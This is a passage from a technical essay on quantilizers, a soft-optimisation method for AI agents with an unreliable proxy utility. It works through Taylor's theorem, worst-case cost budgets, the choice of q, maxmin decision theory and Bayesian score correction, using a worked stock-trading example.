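Financial risk analysts had also solved the optimisation problem in Taylor's theorem for a different purpose. They often describe a portfolio by its *conditional value at risk*, which at a level of 95 per cent is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of cases. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, calls this measure the superquantile and gives an equivalent definition, its dual form. In this form, the superquantile at level α is the highest expected loss under any probability distribution that makes no event more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as the original distribution does.

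This applies to the quantilizer when the loss is proxy utility U, the original distribution is D, and α is 1 − q. The dual form is then the highest expected proxy utility any strategy can achieve under the probability cap. The ordinary definition is the average of U over the top fraction q of D, which is the quantilizer's expected proxy utility. In the example, the top fifth of D contributes 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 30 + 0.15 × 20 = 5.2, and dividing by 0.2 gives 26.

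A risk analyst and a quantilizer's designer use the same mathematics for different purposes. The analyst calculates the expected loss in case the worst outcomes may be up to twenty times as likely as the model implies. For the designer, high values are desirable, and the agent actually controls the probabilities. The designer also applies the mathematics to how the score varies between actions, rather than to how the outcome of a single action varies, so a quantilizer is not cautious about gambles in the way that a quantile maximiser can be.

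The link has some practical value. Rockafellar also gives a formula for conditional value at risk as the smallest value of

x + (1/q) × Σ D(a) × max(0, U(a) − x)

over all numbers x. This is the bound from the proof with x in place of the threshold t. The expression reaches its minimum at the threshold, and sometimes at a range of values above it as well: in the example, every x from 10 to 20 gives the true maximum of 26. An x outside that range still gives a valid bound, only a looser one, such as 29.75 for x = 25. An engineer who can only draw samples from D can therefore estimate a ceiling on what any strategy within the cap could achieve, without knowing the exact threshold, and see how far an approximate quantilizer falls short of it.

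The quantilizer's expected proxy utility also changes smoothly with q, unlike the threshold. When q rises from 0.049 to 0.05 in the example, the expected proxy utility only falls from about 44.3 to 44, but the threshold drops from 30 to 20. Rockafellar lists such jumps among the drawbacks of describing a risk by a quantile alone.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem derives the quantilizer from the constraint but gives no reason to adopt the constraint. Since the constraint is equivalent to the cap on probabilities, anyone who finds the cap arbitrary can fairly say the same of the constraint. The equivalence does show how the cap serves designers, who care about harm. The cap is necessary and sufficient to keep harm within a fixed multiple of D's, whatever form the harm takes.

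It is less obvious that they should want it for every conceivable cost function, because designers usually know something about the costs. If they know that a₅ is the harmful plan, they can move its probability of 0.05 to a₂. The new strategy is still within the caps for q = 0.2, and its expected true utility is 21.5, compared with 16 for the quantilizer. It ranks below the quantilizer under the theorem because its expected proxy utility is also 21.5, compared with 26 for the quantilizer.

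Even vaguer knowledge can change which strategy is optimal. Suppose the designers are sure that a₄ and a₅ have the same hidden cost, and require the inequality only for cost functions that satisfy this. A single cap of 0.25 on the two plans' combined probability then replaces their separate caps. The best strategy gives a₅ probability 0.25 and a₃ probability 0.75, for an expected proxy utility of 40. This is not a quantilizer, since it never chooses a₄ and chooses a₅ 25 times as often as D does. If the designers are wrong and the costs are those of the original example, its expected true utility is −10.

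Developers could also require the inequality only for cost functions that a machine-learning model can represent. They could then train the agent against a second model that searches for the cost functions that penalise it most. This would remove the protection against costs too complicated for that model, and the quantilizer might no longer be the best strategy, because its optimality depends on treating every non-negative cost function as possible.

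A further premise is that some multiple of D's expected cost is an acceptable amount of harm. With q = 0.01, the agent's expected cost can be up to 100 times D's. If D's is 0.001, the agent's is at most 0.1, which the designers might accept. If D's is 10, the agent's could be 1,000. The theorem holds in both cases and for every q, including q = 1, where the quantilizer only imitates D. *When to use quantilization* distinguishes this result from Taylor's guarantee about true utility, which also requires the cost budget k. Without some estimate of k, the designers can tell how many times D's expected cost the agent's might be, but not whether that much harm is acceptable.

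## The worst-case reading and the choice of q

Taylor's theorem applies to every value of q, so it gives designers no way to choose one. In a short post from January 2016, *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor derived the same rule in a second way, which does determine a value of q, provided the designers can say how wrong the proxy is on ordinary actions.

### An adversary with a limited budget

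The only assumption about the proxy is a bound on its average error under the base distribution:

Σ D(a) × |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k.

Many different true utilities satisfy this inequality, and the designers don't know which of them is the real one. Taylor therefore imagines an adversary who sees the agent's strategy and then picks, from all the true utilities within the bound, the one under which that strategy does worst. The agent looks for the strategy whose worst case is best. It may also do nothing, which is worth exactly 0. If p is the probability that the agent acts at all, and S is its distribution over actions when it does, the problem is to find

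max over p and S of [ min over V within the bound of p × Σ S(a)V(a) ].

The solution takes five steps.

1. The adversary never sets V above U. Doing so for some action would use up part of the permitted error and could only help the agent. So V = U − c for some non-negative hidden cost c, and the bound becomes Σ D(a)c(a) ≤ k, which is the cost budget.
2. The probability p only multiplies the result. If the best worst case is positive, the agent should act with certainty, and if it is negative, the agent should not act.
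3. Suppose the agent acts, and let 1/q be the largest factor by which S raises any action's probability above its probability under D. By the conservative cost constraint, the agent's expected hidden cost is at most k/q. The adversary can reach that figure by spending the whole budget on the action with the largest factor. This action then costs k/D(a), and the agent takes it with probability D(a)/q.
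4. The worst case for S is therefore Σ S(a)U(a) − k/q. Strategies with the same largest factor all lose the same k/q, so the best of them is the one with the highest expected proxy utility. By the earlier theorem, that is the q-quantilizer.
5. The agent uses the q with the highest worst case, and acts only if this is positive.

The guaranteed value of a q-quantilizer is thus

G = (expected U under the q-quantilizer) − k/q.

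Carey proves the same guarantee and gives a reason to expect k to be modest. A good teacher may leave something out of the stated objective, but should then show it in the demonstrations. For example, a trader who forgets to write "don't crash the market" into U will still hardly ever crash the market when demonstrating how to trade.

The absolute value makes Taylor's bound stricter than necessary. Since the adversary gains nothing from understatements, the designers only have to bound the average overstatement, counting understatements as zero.

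### How the best q depends on the budget

In the trading example, only a₅ has a hidden cost, 200, and D gives it a probability of 0.01, so k = 2.

| q | Expected U | Worst-case hidden cost k/q | Guaranteed value G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 16.4 | 4 | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

The best choice is q = 0.2. The 0.2-quantilizer's guaranteed value of 16 equals its expected true utility in the original example, where the whole budget falls on a plan at its cap. If the budget had fallen instead on a₁, which this quantilizer never takes, its expected true utility would have been 26.

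One can find the best q without trying every value. Let T be the sum of D(a)U(a) over the top fraction q, so that G = (T − k)/q. Increasing q slightly adds probability at the threshold score, which raises G whenever that score is above the current G, just as a student's average rises when the next mark is above it. So one starts with the highest-scoring action and keeps adding the next highest until the next score is below G. With a₅ alone, G is −100. Adding a₄, which scores 30, raises G to 4, and adding a₃, which scores 20, raises it to 16. Plan a₂ scores only 10, so one leaves it out.

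The same procedure gives the best q for any budget.

| Cost budget k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.7 | 0.01 | 100 − 100k |
| 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.05 | 44 − 20k |
| 1.2 to 3.2 | 0.2 | 26 − 5k |
| 3.2 to 8.2 | 0.5 | 16.4 − 2k |
| above 8.2 | do nothing | 0 |

With a budget above 8.2, even imitating the human trader has a negative worst case, so the agent should not act. Not acting is different from plan a₁, leaving the account alone. Plan a₁ belongs to A, so the adversary may give it a hidden cost, perhaps because the client urgently needed the shares sold. Not acting has no such cost only because Taylor assumes its value is 0. The designers could hardly assume that for an agent that is halfway through flying a plane.

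If all actions had the same score, q = 1 would be best, since a smaller q would raise the possible cost and gain nothing. If the budget k is zero, it is best to take the highest-scoring action in D's support. With five plans, this remains best for budgets up to 0.7. When D covers a continuous range of actions, it is never best for any k above zero, because as q shrinks, the top fraction contributes less and less to T while k stays the same, so the guarantee falls without limit (provided the average score under D is finite).

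Choosing q by its guaranteed value uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, which weakens the protection that a fixed q gives against an inflated score. Suppose the proxy utility of a₅ were 200 instead of 100. If the designers kept k = 2, they would now choose q = 0.05 and expect a guaranteed value of 24. But if the true utility of a₅ is still −100, its hidden cost is now 300 and k should be 3. With k = 3, the best q is again 0.2 and the guaranteed value is 16, as before.

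Underestimating k also loses more guaranteed value than overestimating it. If k is 2 but the designers assume 3.5, they choose q = 0.5 and have a guaranteed value of 12.4 instead of 16. If they assume 1, they choose q = 0.05 and expect a guaranteed value of 24, but have only 4. At q = 0.01, the guaranteed value is 100 lower than they expect for every unit by which they underestimate k.

The guarantee depends on the average error under D, and the largest error can be a poor guide to that average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies on a small set of possible outputs. Both overstate the reward of some output by as much as 0.9, but the first overrates outputs that are rare under the base distribution, while the second makes its largest error on a common one. Softmax sampling against the first proxy raises the true reward from about 0.31 to about 0.67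 before further optimisation brings it down to 0.40. Optimising against the second lowers the true reward from the start. Such a proxy has a large k, so the guarantee would favour a q close to 1 or not acting at all.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that moderate optimisation beats both extremes, but its argument limits how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true objective. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable maximiser causes a catastrophe and would have done better to ignore the proxy. Yet for any number of bits, there is some proxy for which weak enough optimisation beats ignoring it, provided that some of the policies the agent might otherwise have followed are better than others. Taylor's problem has no such guarantee, because the adversary can make every difference in score spurious if the budget is large enough,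 whereas in the 2026 paper the proxy's designer can make its limited information useful.

Carey had to choose q by experiment. On the simulated hopping robot, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, and those with larger q did not clearly improve on it. On the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

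### A limit or a price

Designers can trade proxy utility against hidden cost in two natural ways. They can limit the worst-case cost and maximise expected proxy utility within that limit, as in the 2015 theorem. Or they can subtract the worst-case cost, multiplied by some weight, from expected proxy utility and maximise the difference, as in the 2016 argument, where the weight is 1.

Limiting the worst-case cost and subtracting it from expected utility at a fixed rate lead to the same set of quantilizers. In the example, going from q = 1 to q = 0.5 raises the worst-case cost by 2 and expected proxy utility by 8.2, a gain of 4.1 per unit of cost. The gain per unit falls to 1.6 from 0.5 to 0.2, 0.6 from 0.2 to 0.05, and 0.35 from 0.05 to 0.01. A designer with a cost limit of 10 stops at q = 0.2, where the cost reaches that limit. A designer who subtracts one unit of utility per unit of cost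 also stops there, because going on to 0.05 would gain only 0.6 per unit.

Since the gains keep shrinking, every limit corresponds to some price, but different limits can share a price. With a limit of 20, the best choice is q = 0.1. The only price at which q = 0.1 is optimal is 0.6, and at that price every q from 0.05 to 0.2 is equally good.

The worst-case argument fixes the trade-off between hidden cost and proxy utility, though it doesn't recommend a new kind of agent. Because V = U − c, one unit of hidden cost cancels exactly one unit of proxy utility, so the designers have no further weight to choose. They no longer need to decide what multiple of D's expected cost they can tolerate, but they do need to know k.

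### Estimating the budget from data

The budget k is an average of the difference between U and V, and the designers couldn't write down V. So they may seem to have only replaced one arbitrary number with another.

A possible reply is that k concerns only ordinary actions, and people can often judge an outcome they couldn't have specified in advance. The designers can draw a sample of actions from D, have people assess the outcome of each, and compare those assessments with the proxy, much as machine-learning researchers test a model on data held back from training. Records of past human decisions would suit this, since their consequences have already happened. A standard inequality then uses the average error in the sample to give an upper limit on the average error over the whole distribution. This limit, called a *generalisation bound*, can serve as k. The designers then choose q from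 the measured reliability of their proxy, so a better-tested proxy permits a smaller q.

The bound needs a lot of data. Suppose the designers know that no trading plan has a hidden cost above 200, and that the average cost in their sample is 2. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest method, then gives these budgets at 95 per cent confidence.

| Plans assessed | Budget k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
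|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.7 | do nothing | 0 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 12.1 |

Sharper inequalities would need fewer assessments, but bounds derived purely from theory can be very loose. One such upper bound on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits is about 16 per cent, when the estimated true rate is 1.8 per cent. Overestimating by the same factor would turn a budget of 2 into about 18, and the trading agent would never trade.

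The method is weakest for rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million action with a hidden cost of one million adds 1 to the true k, but a sample of 10,000 actions has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The designers could allow for costs of that size in Hoeffding's inequality, but this would add about 12,000 to the budget and make the budget useless. They must therefore assume a maximum cost that their data can't confirm.

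The assessors supply only an estimate of V, which can also be wrong. The proxy's average error is at most its average distance from that estimate plus the estimate's average distance from V. More assessments measure only the first distance more precisely. If neither the proxy nor the estimate accounts for a harm that takes ten years to appear, the measured k can be close to zero while the true k is large. The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample, so if trading conditions change, past records may be a poor guide to the current k.

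Even a valid bound can be hard to stick to. With 10,000 assessments, the designers should use q = 0.5 and accept an expected proxy utility of 16.4. But they can see that q = 0.2 would score 26, and using a slightly lower q than the bound recommends will usually do no visible harm. In the example, the 0.2-quantilizer takes the harmful plan only once in twenty decisions.

### Why the top of the ranking stays in

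The ordinary quantilizer includes the extreme end of the ranking because an average error bound gives no reason to single it out. If the trouble lies there, it seems natural to exclude it and draw from, say, the 90th to the 99th percentile.

In the example, suppose the agent skips a₅ and draws from the next fifth of D, which consists of a₄, a₃ and a small part of a₂. Its expected proxy utility is 21.5. The adversary now moves the budget to a₄, which can have a hidden cost of 50 because its base probability is 0.04. The agent takes a₄ with probability 0.2, so its expected cost is 10, the same as before. Skipping a₅ therefore lowers the guaranteed value from the ordinary quantilizer's 16 to 11.5, because it reduces proxy utility without reducing the worst-case cost.

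That changes if the designers know that some scores are less reliable than others. Instead of a single score, they could give each action a probability distribution over its true utility, wider where they know less. They can then test these distributions on a sample from D by measuring how surprising each true value is (the negative logarithm of the probability density that the distribution gave it). A generalisation bound on average surprise replaces the bound on average error. Once a constant is added to keep surprise from being negative, its average under the agent's strategy, like that of any cost, can be at most 1/q times its average under D. The agent then looks for the strategy with the best worst case over all true utilities whose average surprise is within this limit.

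The best strategy is often still a quantilizer, but sometimes it leaves out the top-ranked actions. Under the original bound, a hidden cost of 50 uses the same share of the adversary's budget on any two equally common actions. Under the new bound, the same cost uses very little of the budget on an action whose value is uncertain by hundreds, so the adversary can lower that action's value and keep most of its budget.

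A simplified version shows how this removes the top-scoring plan. Suppose the designers regard the score of a₅ as uncertain by 100 and trust the other scores, so that an error on a₅ counts against the budget only beyond 100. The adversary can then reduce a₅ from 100 to 0 without using any of the budget. The best strategy is a quantilizer that ranks the plans by these reduced scores, with a₅ tied for last place. With the original hidden costs, the excess error on a₅ is 100, so k is 1 and the best q is 0.19. The agent takes a₃ 79 per cent of the time, a₄ 21 per cent and a₅ never. Its guaranteed value is about 16.8, and its expected true utility is 22.1.

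Always taking the 99th-percentile action instead of choosing at random can be risky. In the example, the plan just below the top 1 per cent of D is a₄, which has a proxy utility of 30. An agent that always takes a₄ makes it 25 times as likely as under D, so the worst-case cost is 50 and the guaranteed value is −20. The danger grows when there are more actions to choose from. If the 99th-percentile action has a base probability of one in a million, a budget of 2 allows it a hidden cost of two million. A bound on average error doesn't make that particular action safe, even if almost all of its neighbours are harmless.

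A single action with a middling proxy score can be the right choice if the designers know how the errors are distributed. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, written after a project at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, works through several cases in which the agent knows the distributions of true utilities and errors. The agent can then calculate the expected true utility at each proxy score and take the action with the highest. In one case, each action's error follows a bell curve whose width varies at random from action to action. The best actions have proxy scores quite close to the average, because a very high score is mostly a sign of a wide error curve. In another case, the errors come from several sources with different averages, so expected true utility rises and falls more than once as the score increases, and cutting off the top scores wouldn't remove all the misleading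 ones.

None of these agents needs to randomise or guard against an adversary, but all of them depend on having the right distribution. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* points out that an agent with a mistaken distribution is again maximising a proxy, namely expected utility under its mistaken beliefs. If the trading agent's designers believed that the hidden cost of a₅ was 50, such an agent would value a₅ at 50, prefer it to a₄ at 30, and crash the market every time.

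## Is a quantilizer an expected-utility maximiser?

An agent that maximises expected utility never gains by choosing at random. But the best quantilizer in the trading example chooses at random among three plans, and its guaranteed value would be lower if it always chose any one of them.

*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) states the condition under which randomising can help. A way of valuing strategies is convex if it never values a mixture above the weighted average of its parts. Expected utility is convex, and any argument for strictly preferring a random choice has to use a standard that isn't, such as guaranteed value. With a cost budget of 2, always taking a₃ guarantees 6.7, always taking a₄ −20 and always taking a₅ −100, but the 0.2-quantilizer, which mixes the three actions, guarantees 16.

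A Bayesian designer would instead assign probabilities to the possible hidden costs, subtract each plan's expected cost from its score, and take the plan with the highest result. If she is certain that a₅ has a hidden cost of 200 and the others have none, she takes a₄. If she is right, she gets 30 and the quantilizer gets 16. If she is wrong, and the budget has gone into a hidden cost of 50 on a₄, she gets −20 and the quantilizer still gets 16.

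Doubt alone doesn't make her randomise. Suppose she thinks one of these two cases must hold. She takes a₄ if she is more than 80 per cent sure the cost is on a₅, takes a₃ if she is between 40 and 80 per cent sure, and otherwise takes a₅. Whatever her probabilities, she expects at least 20, so by her own estimate she always does better than the quantilizer.

### The adversary's best cost function

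To find a belief that would make the quantilizer's mixture acceptable to a Bayesian, one can reverse the order of the worst-case problem. Suppose the adversary has to announce the hidden costs first, and the agent then takes the plan with the highest U − c. The adversary wants that highest value to be as low as possible. Spending the whole budget on a₅ is wasteful, since the agent then moves to a₄ and gets 30. It is better to bring a₅ down only to the level of a₄, then lower both to the level of a₃, and then lower all three together until the budget runs out. If G is the final level, the costs are

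c*(a) = max(U(a) − G, 0), where G solves Σ D(a) × max(U(a) − G, 0) = k.

The sum falls as G rises, so only one G solves the equation for a given positive k. In the example it is 16.

| Plan | D | U | Cost c* | D × c* | U − c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₅ | 0.01 | 100 | 84 | 0.84 | 16 |
| a₄ | 0.04 | 30 | 14 | 0.56 | 16 |
| a₃ | 0.15 | 20 | 4 | 0.60 | 16 |
| a₂ | 0.30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| a₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

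The fifth column adds up to 2, which is the whole budget. Under these costs every action is worth min(U, G), so no strategy, random or not, can get more than G on average. Therefore no strategy can guarantee more than G.

The quantilizer reaches the ceiling. Let q be the total base probability of the actions that score above G, and let T be the sum of D(a)U(a) over those actions. The equation for G then becomes T − qG = k, so G = (T − k)/q, which is the guaranteed value of the q-quantilizer. Here T is 5.2 and q is 0.2, so G is again 16.

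So the quantilizer does maximise expected utility, for the *capped utility* min(U, G). A plan that scores 100 counts for no more than one that scores 20, because both are above the cap. But the capped utility doesn't determine the mixture. An agent that always takes a₅ maximises it just as well, and so does one that picks a₃, a₄ and a₅ with equal probability, although the first has a guaranteed value of −100 and the second −16.7.

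Only the worst-case requirement determines the quantilizer's probabilities. The quantilizer makes each of the three plans five times as likely as under D, so the adversary takes away 10 whichever plan he uses the budget on. Any other mixture of the three makes at least one plan more than five times as likely, so the mixture's guaranteed value is below 16. One can therefore describe the best quantilizer as a satisficer that accepts every plan scoring above G and chooses among the accepted plans in proportion to D.

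The costs c* can also be expected costs under a belief. Suppose a Bayesian thinks the whole cost budget falls on one plan, but doesn't know which. She gives a probability of 0.42 to a cost of 200 on a₅, 0.28 to a cost of 50 on a₄, and 0.30 to a cost of 13.3 on a₃, so her expected costs are 84, 14 and 4. Statisticians call such a belief a *least favourable prior*. She is indifferent between the three plans, so she would accept the quantilizer's mixture but has no reason to prefer it to any one of them.

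With any other belief consistent with the budget, her favourite plan has an expected value of at least 16. For instance, if she thinks each of the five plans is equally likely to carry the whole budget, she takes a₅ and expects 60, while she would expect 20 from the quantilizer.

The least favourable prior is hard to accept as a belief about the world. If the proxy utility of a₅ were 200 and the budget were still 2, G would rise to 24 and the expected costs of the top three plans would become 176, 6 and 0. The expected cost of a₃ would fall from 4 to 0 only because the score of a₅ had changed. The quantilizer behaves as if it had this prior, but its designers don't have to believe it.

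### When the costs are fixed

The adversary must choose the costs before the agent draws its action. In Carey's definition of the problem, the agent commits to a strategy, the adversary chooses the worst hidden costs for that strategy, and then the agent draws an action at random from it.

If the adversary could wait for the draw, he would put the whole budget on whichever plan was drawn. The plans a₁ to a₅ would then be worth −4, 3.3, 6.7, −20 and −100. The best strategy would be to always take a₃, while the quantilizer would average −4.

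The required order holds naturally for most hidden costs, since whether a trade would crash the market doesn't depend on a number the agent draws in private. It could fail if a rival saw the agent's trade before it went through and chose the damage in response. Icard excludes cases in which an opponent learns a player's strategy before moving, as in a rigged game of rock-paper-scissors, because randomising is then trivially useful. The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on such an opponent, because the adversary can limit the agent to 16 even if he announces the costs c* in advance.

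An agent that applied the worst-case standard again after the draw would never act. Suppose it draws a₄, which has a worst case of −20. The worst case of a fresh draw is 16, so the agent would discard a₄ and draw again. It would do the same with any other plan, because every individual plan has a worst case below 16. A quantilizer therefore has to evaluate its strategy once, before the draw, and then carry out whichever plan comes up.

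### Maxmin expected utility

Economists have a theory of choice that allows this kind of randomising. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They begin with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Someone wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability fits these preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in urn B.

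Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If every mixture of colours is possible, the lowest expected value of a bet on either red or black from urn B is $0. But someone who tosses a fair coin to choose the colour has a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so their expected value is always $50. The quantilizer also randomises to improve its worst-case expected result.

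Two of the axioms allow this. Under the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory, if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportions with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state of the world. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. A person's preferences satisfy these axioms, together with standard conditions such as transitivity, exactly when the person maximises the lowest expected utility over some set of priors. A mixture in their theory gives a lottery in each state, so the state is settled before the lottery is drawn, as in the quantilizer's problem.

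For the trading agent, a state is a hidden cost function and an option is a plan, worth U(a) − c(a). The set contains every prior under which drawing a plan from D has an expected hidden cost of at most k. A quantilizer whose q gives the best guarantee is therefore a maxmin expected-utility maximiser. It violates the full independence axiom because it values the mixture more than any single plan in it.

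Why should designers accept this standard? Gilboa and Schmeidler cite Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought a minimax solution generally reasonable when the experimenter has no prior or doesn't know it. Designers who have measured the average error of a proxy, but can't tell which actions it overrates, are in a similar position. Icard finds only two good reasons to randomise, and one of them could apply here: an agent that is unsure what to do may find that the best option it knows of involves chance. (His other reason is limited memory, which plays no part in the quantilizer's problem.)

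In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if f's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as g's. Choosing the quantilizer over always taking a₄ is subjectively rational. It is not objectively rational, because always taking a₄ does better if the cost is on a₅, though it does worse if the cost is on a₄.

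The 0.2-quantilizer has the stronger kind against imitating the human trader. Its expected proxy utility is 17.8 higher than the trader's. Since it makes no plan more than five times as likely, its expected hidden cost can exceed the trader's by at most four times the budget, or 8. This leaves it ahead by at least 9.8 under every cost function within the budget. Anyone who accepts the budget has to accept this comparison, whether or not they are pessimistic.

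The set of priors can also stand for several people who must agree on a strategy. Suppose three overseers accept the budget, but each is certain that a different one of a₃, a₄ and a₅ carries all of it. Each values the quantilizer at 16, whereas any single plan is worth 10 or less to at least one of them. Icard describes a similar case in drug trials, where a researcher who only wants to learn whether a drug works may not need random assignment, but one who must convince a sceptical agency may, because the agency could find fault with any particular assignment.

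The axioms give less support than they may seem to. Nehring (2016) argues that a representation theorem compactly redescribes behaviour but does not explain it, and he cites maxmin theory as a case where the suggested explanation is hard to substantiate. The theorem can't show that a person who obeys the axioms has a set of priors in mind. Designers of a quantilizer instead choose the set first and derive the behaviour from it, so they need reasons for the set that the axioms don't supply.

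A set of possible costs also doesn't settle the decision without a standard for comparing strategies. Leonard Savage proposed minimising the largest *regret*, meaning how much more the agent could have had if it had known the costs. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their result doesn't concern this rule. With the same budget of 2, an agent following the rule takes a₅, a₄ and a₃ with probabilities 0.38, 0.13 and 0.49. Its largest regret is 54.6, against 84 for the quantilizer, which usually passes up a₅ even when a₅ is harmless. But the regret-minimising agent's expected true utility can be as low as −24.6. Designers who fear a crash more than a missed opportunity therefore have a reason to prefer the quantilizer, though that reason comes from their priorities and not from the budget.

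### Correcting the estimates instead

A Bayesian can also handle an unreliable proxy by correcting the scores and then maximising. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, James Smith and Robert Winkler seem to have introduced the term "optimizer's curse" in 2006, and they treated the problem with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The method uses the whole set of options to estimate how much true values usually vary, then pulls each estimate towards the average, moving the least reliable estimates furthest.

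For example, suppose the designers believe that the true utilities of trading plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and suppose the error in each score has a standard deviation of 5. The corrected score is then 10 plus 0.8 times the distance of the original score from 10. This gives 82 for a₅, 26 for a₄ and 18 for a₃. When every score is equally reliable, as here, the correction lowers these scores without changing their ranking, so the agent still takes a₅ and crashes the market.

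Now suppose the designers recognise that the proxy is much less reliable for strange plans and give a₅ an error of 100. Its corrected score is about 10.9, so the agent takes a₄, which has the highest true utility. The designers don't need a precise estimate, because the agent makes the same choice for any a₅ error above about 21.5, little more than four times the error for the other plans. If they know this much, correcting the scores gives 30, compared with 16 for the quantilizer.

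For an agent with accurate beliefs, this method can't be improved on. The AI Safety Camp team shows that such an agent is not disappointed on average, because its estimate accounts for the proxy's errors. The team doubts that anyone can supply those beliefs. The best-scoring actions are usually far from those designers have data on, so the decision depends heavily on the prior. One could add a second distribution for possible mistakes in the prior, but that distribution may be mistaken too. The team expects the first correction to help, but expects little from further layers.

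In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues more generally against maximising any fixed proxy for what one values. He builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy measures only some of the features. Maximising the proxy then pushes every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still devoted to those features could be used to raise the proxy instead.

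In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty. If both start at 3, an agent that maximises happiness alone raises it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to 0, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, the same agent slightly improves the total, which starts at 4. Neth therefore adds a condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and that every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were.

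Anyone who wants to apply decision theory therefore faces a dilemma, because the true utility function is usually too complicated to write down and a simpler one risks this failure. A corrected score avoids the failure only if the correction accounts for the features that the proxy leaves out. Neth also rejects the idea that an agent need only obey the axioms of rational choice, since an agent with disastrous aims can obey all of them. By the same reasoning, it counts little against a quantilizer that it breaks the independence axiom, and little in its favour that it satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

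Neth finds "chill optimization" the most plausible remedy. It means maximising the best available proxy, stopping when true utility starts to fall, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires no base distribution, but someone must notice the decline in time and identify its cause, and the agent must allow itself to be switched off. A quantilizer's designers need evidence earlier, in the form of a bound on the proxy's average error under D. This timing matters more for a market crash, which nobody can reverse by stopping afterwards, than for a decline in the quality of published research, another of Neth's examples.

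### Whether any rule can be justified this way

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a forum post from January 2023, proposes using a generalisation bound on the proxy's error to set q. One commenter objected that almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, much as almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. If so, a proof that a quantilizer is optimal in the worst case is only weak evidence in its favour.

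The mathematics supports the commenter. Suppose an agent maximises its expected proxy utility minus a penalty R(S), where R is any continuous convex function of its strategy. Then

Σ S(a)U(a) − R(S) = min over c of [Σ S(a)(U(a) − c(a)) + R*(c)],

where R*(c) is the largest value of Σ S(a)c(a) − R(S) over all strategies S. The right-hand side is a worst case over hidden costs, in which the adversary pays a price R*(c) for using the cost function c. Every such penalty therefore corresponds to some adversary. The quantilizer's penalty is k times the largest ratio S(a)/D(a), and its adversary is the one with the cost budget.

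Different assumptions about the hidden costs lead to quite different rules.

| What the designers assume about hidden costs | Rule with the best worst case |
|---|---|
| They are never negative, and their average under D is at most k | Quantilizer |
| Each is between zero and the same fixed limit, with no bound on the average | Maximiser |
| Their average under D is at most k, but they can be negative without limit | Imitating D |
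| Their exponential average under D, (1/β) ln Σ D(a)exp(βc(a)), has a fixed bound | Softmax with the same β |
| Either a₅ costs 200 or a₄ costs 50, and the other plans cost nothing | Always taking a₃ |

The second row holds because the worst case lowers every action's value by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Carey proves the third, which holds because any departure from D could then lose an unlimited amount. In the last row, always taking a₃ guarantees 20, more than the quantilizer's 16, so maxmin reasoning doesn't favour randomising in itself. The trading agent randomises because its designers know only the average cost, and that cost could fall on any plan.

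The post's author replied that the contribution was to identify the worst-case problem that designers actually want to solve, with a bound that has an intuitive meaning and that they can determine without guessing. This is the right kind of answer, because the assumptions in the table can be compared directly. The maximiser's assumption takes no account of the evidence that ordinary actions do little harm on average, and allows an everyday trade to be as costly as a bizarre scheme. Softmax needs a bound on the exponential average of the cost, which weights rare, large costs far more heavily than an ordinary average does. With β at 0.0335, a hidden cost of 200 on a₅ alone has an exponential average of about 66, while a cost of 2 on every plan has an exponential average of only 2, though the ordinary average is 2 in both cases. A bound loose enough to allow the actual cost of a₅ would leave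 softmax with a guaranteed value below −40.

The quantilizer's assumption allows a rare action to be catastrophic, and it involves a quantity that designers can at least partly estimate from ordinary decisions. It also supposes that the designers know nothing else about where the costs are. For example, if the trading agent's designers could rule out hidden costs on a₃, always taking a₃ would guarantee 20, and the 0.2-quantilizer would no longer have the best worst case.

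## Which hidden costs and which base distributions the guarantee covers

The quantilizer's guaranteed value rests on the assumptions that hidden costs are never negative and that their average under D is at most k. The first assumption can fail if the proxy sometimes understates an action's value, and the second can fail if people's ordinary behaviour is more dangerous than it looks.

### Proxies that also understate

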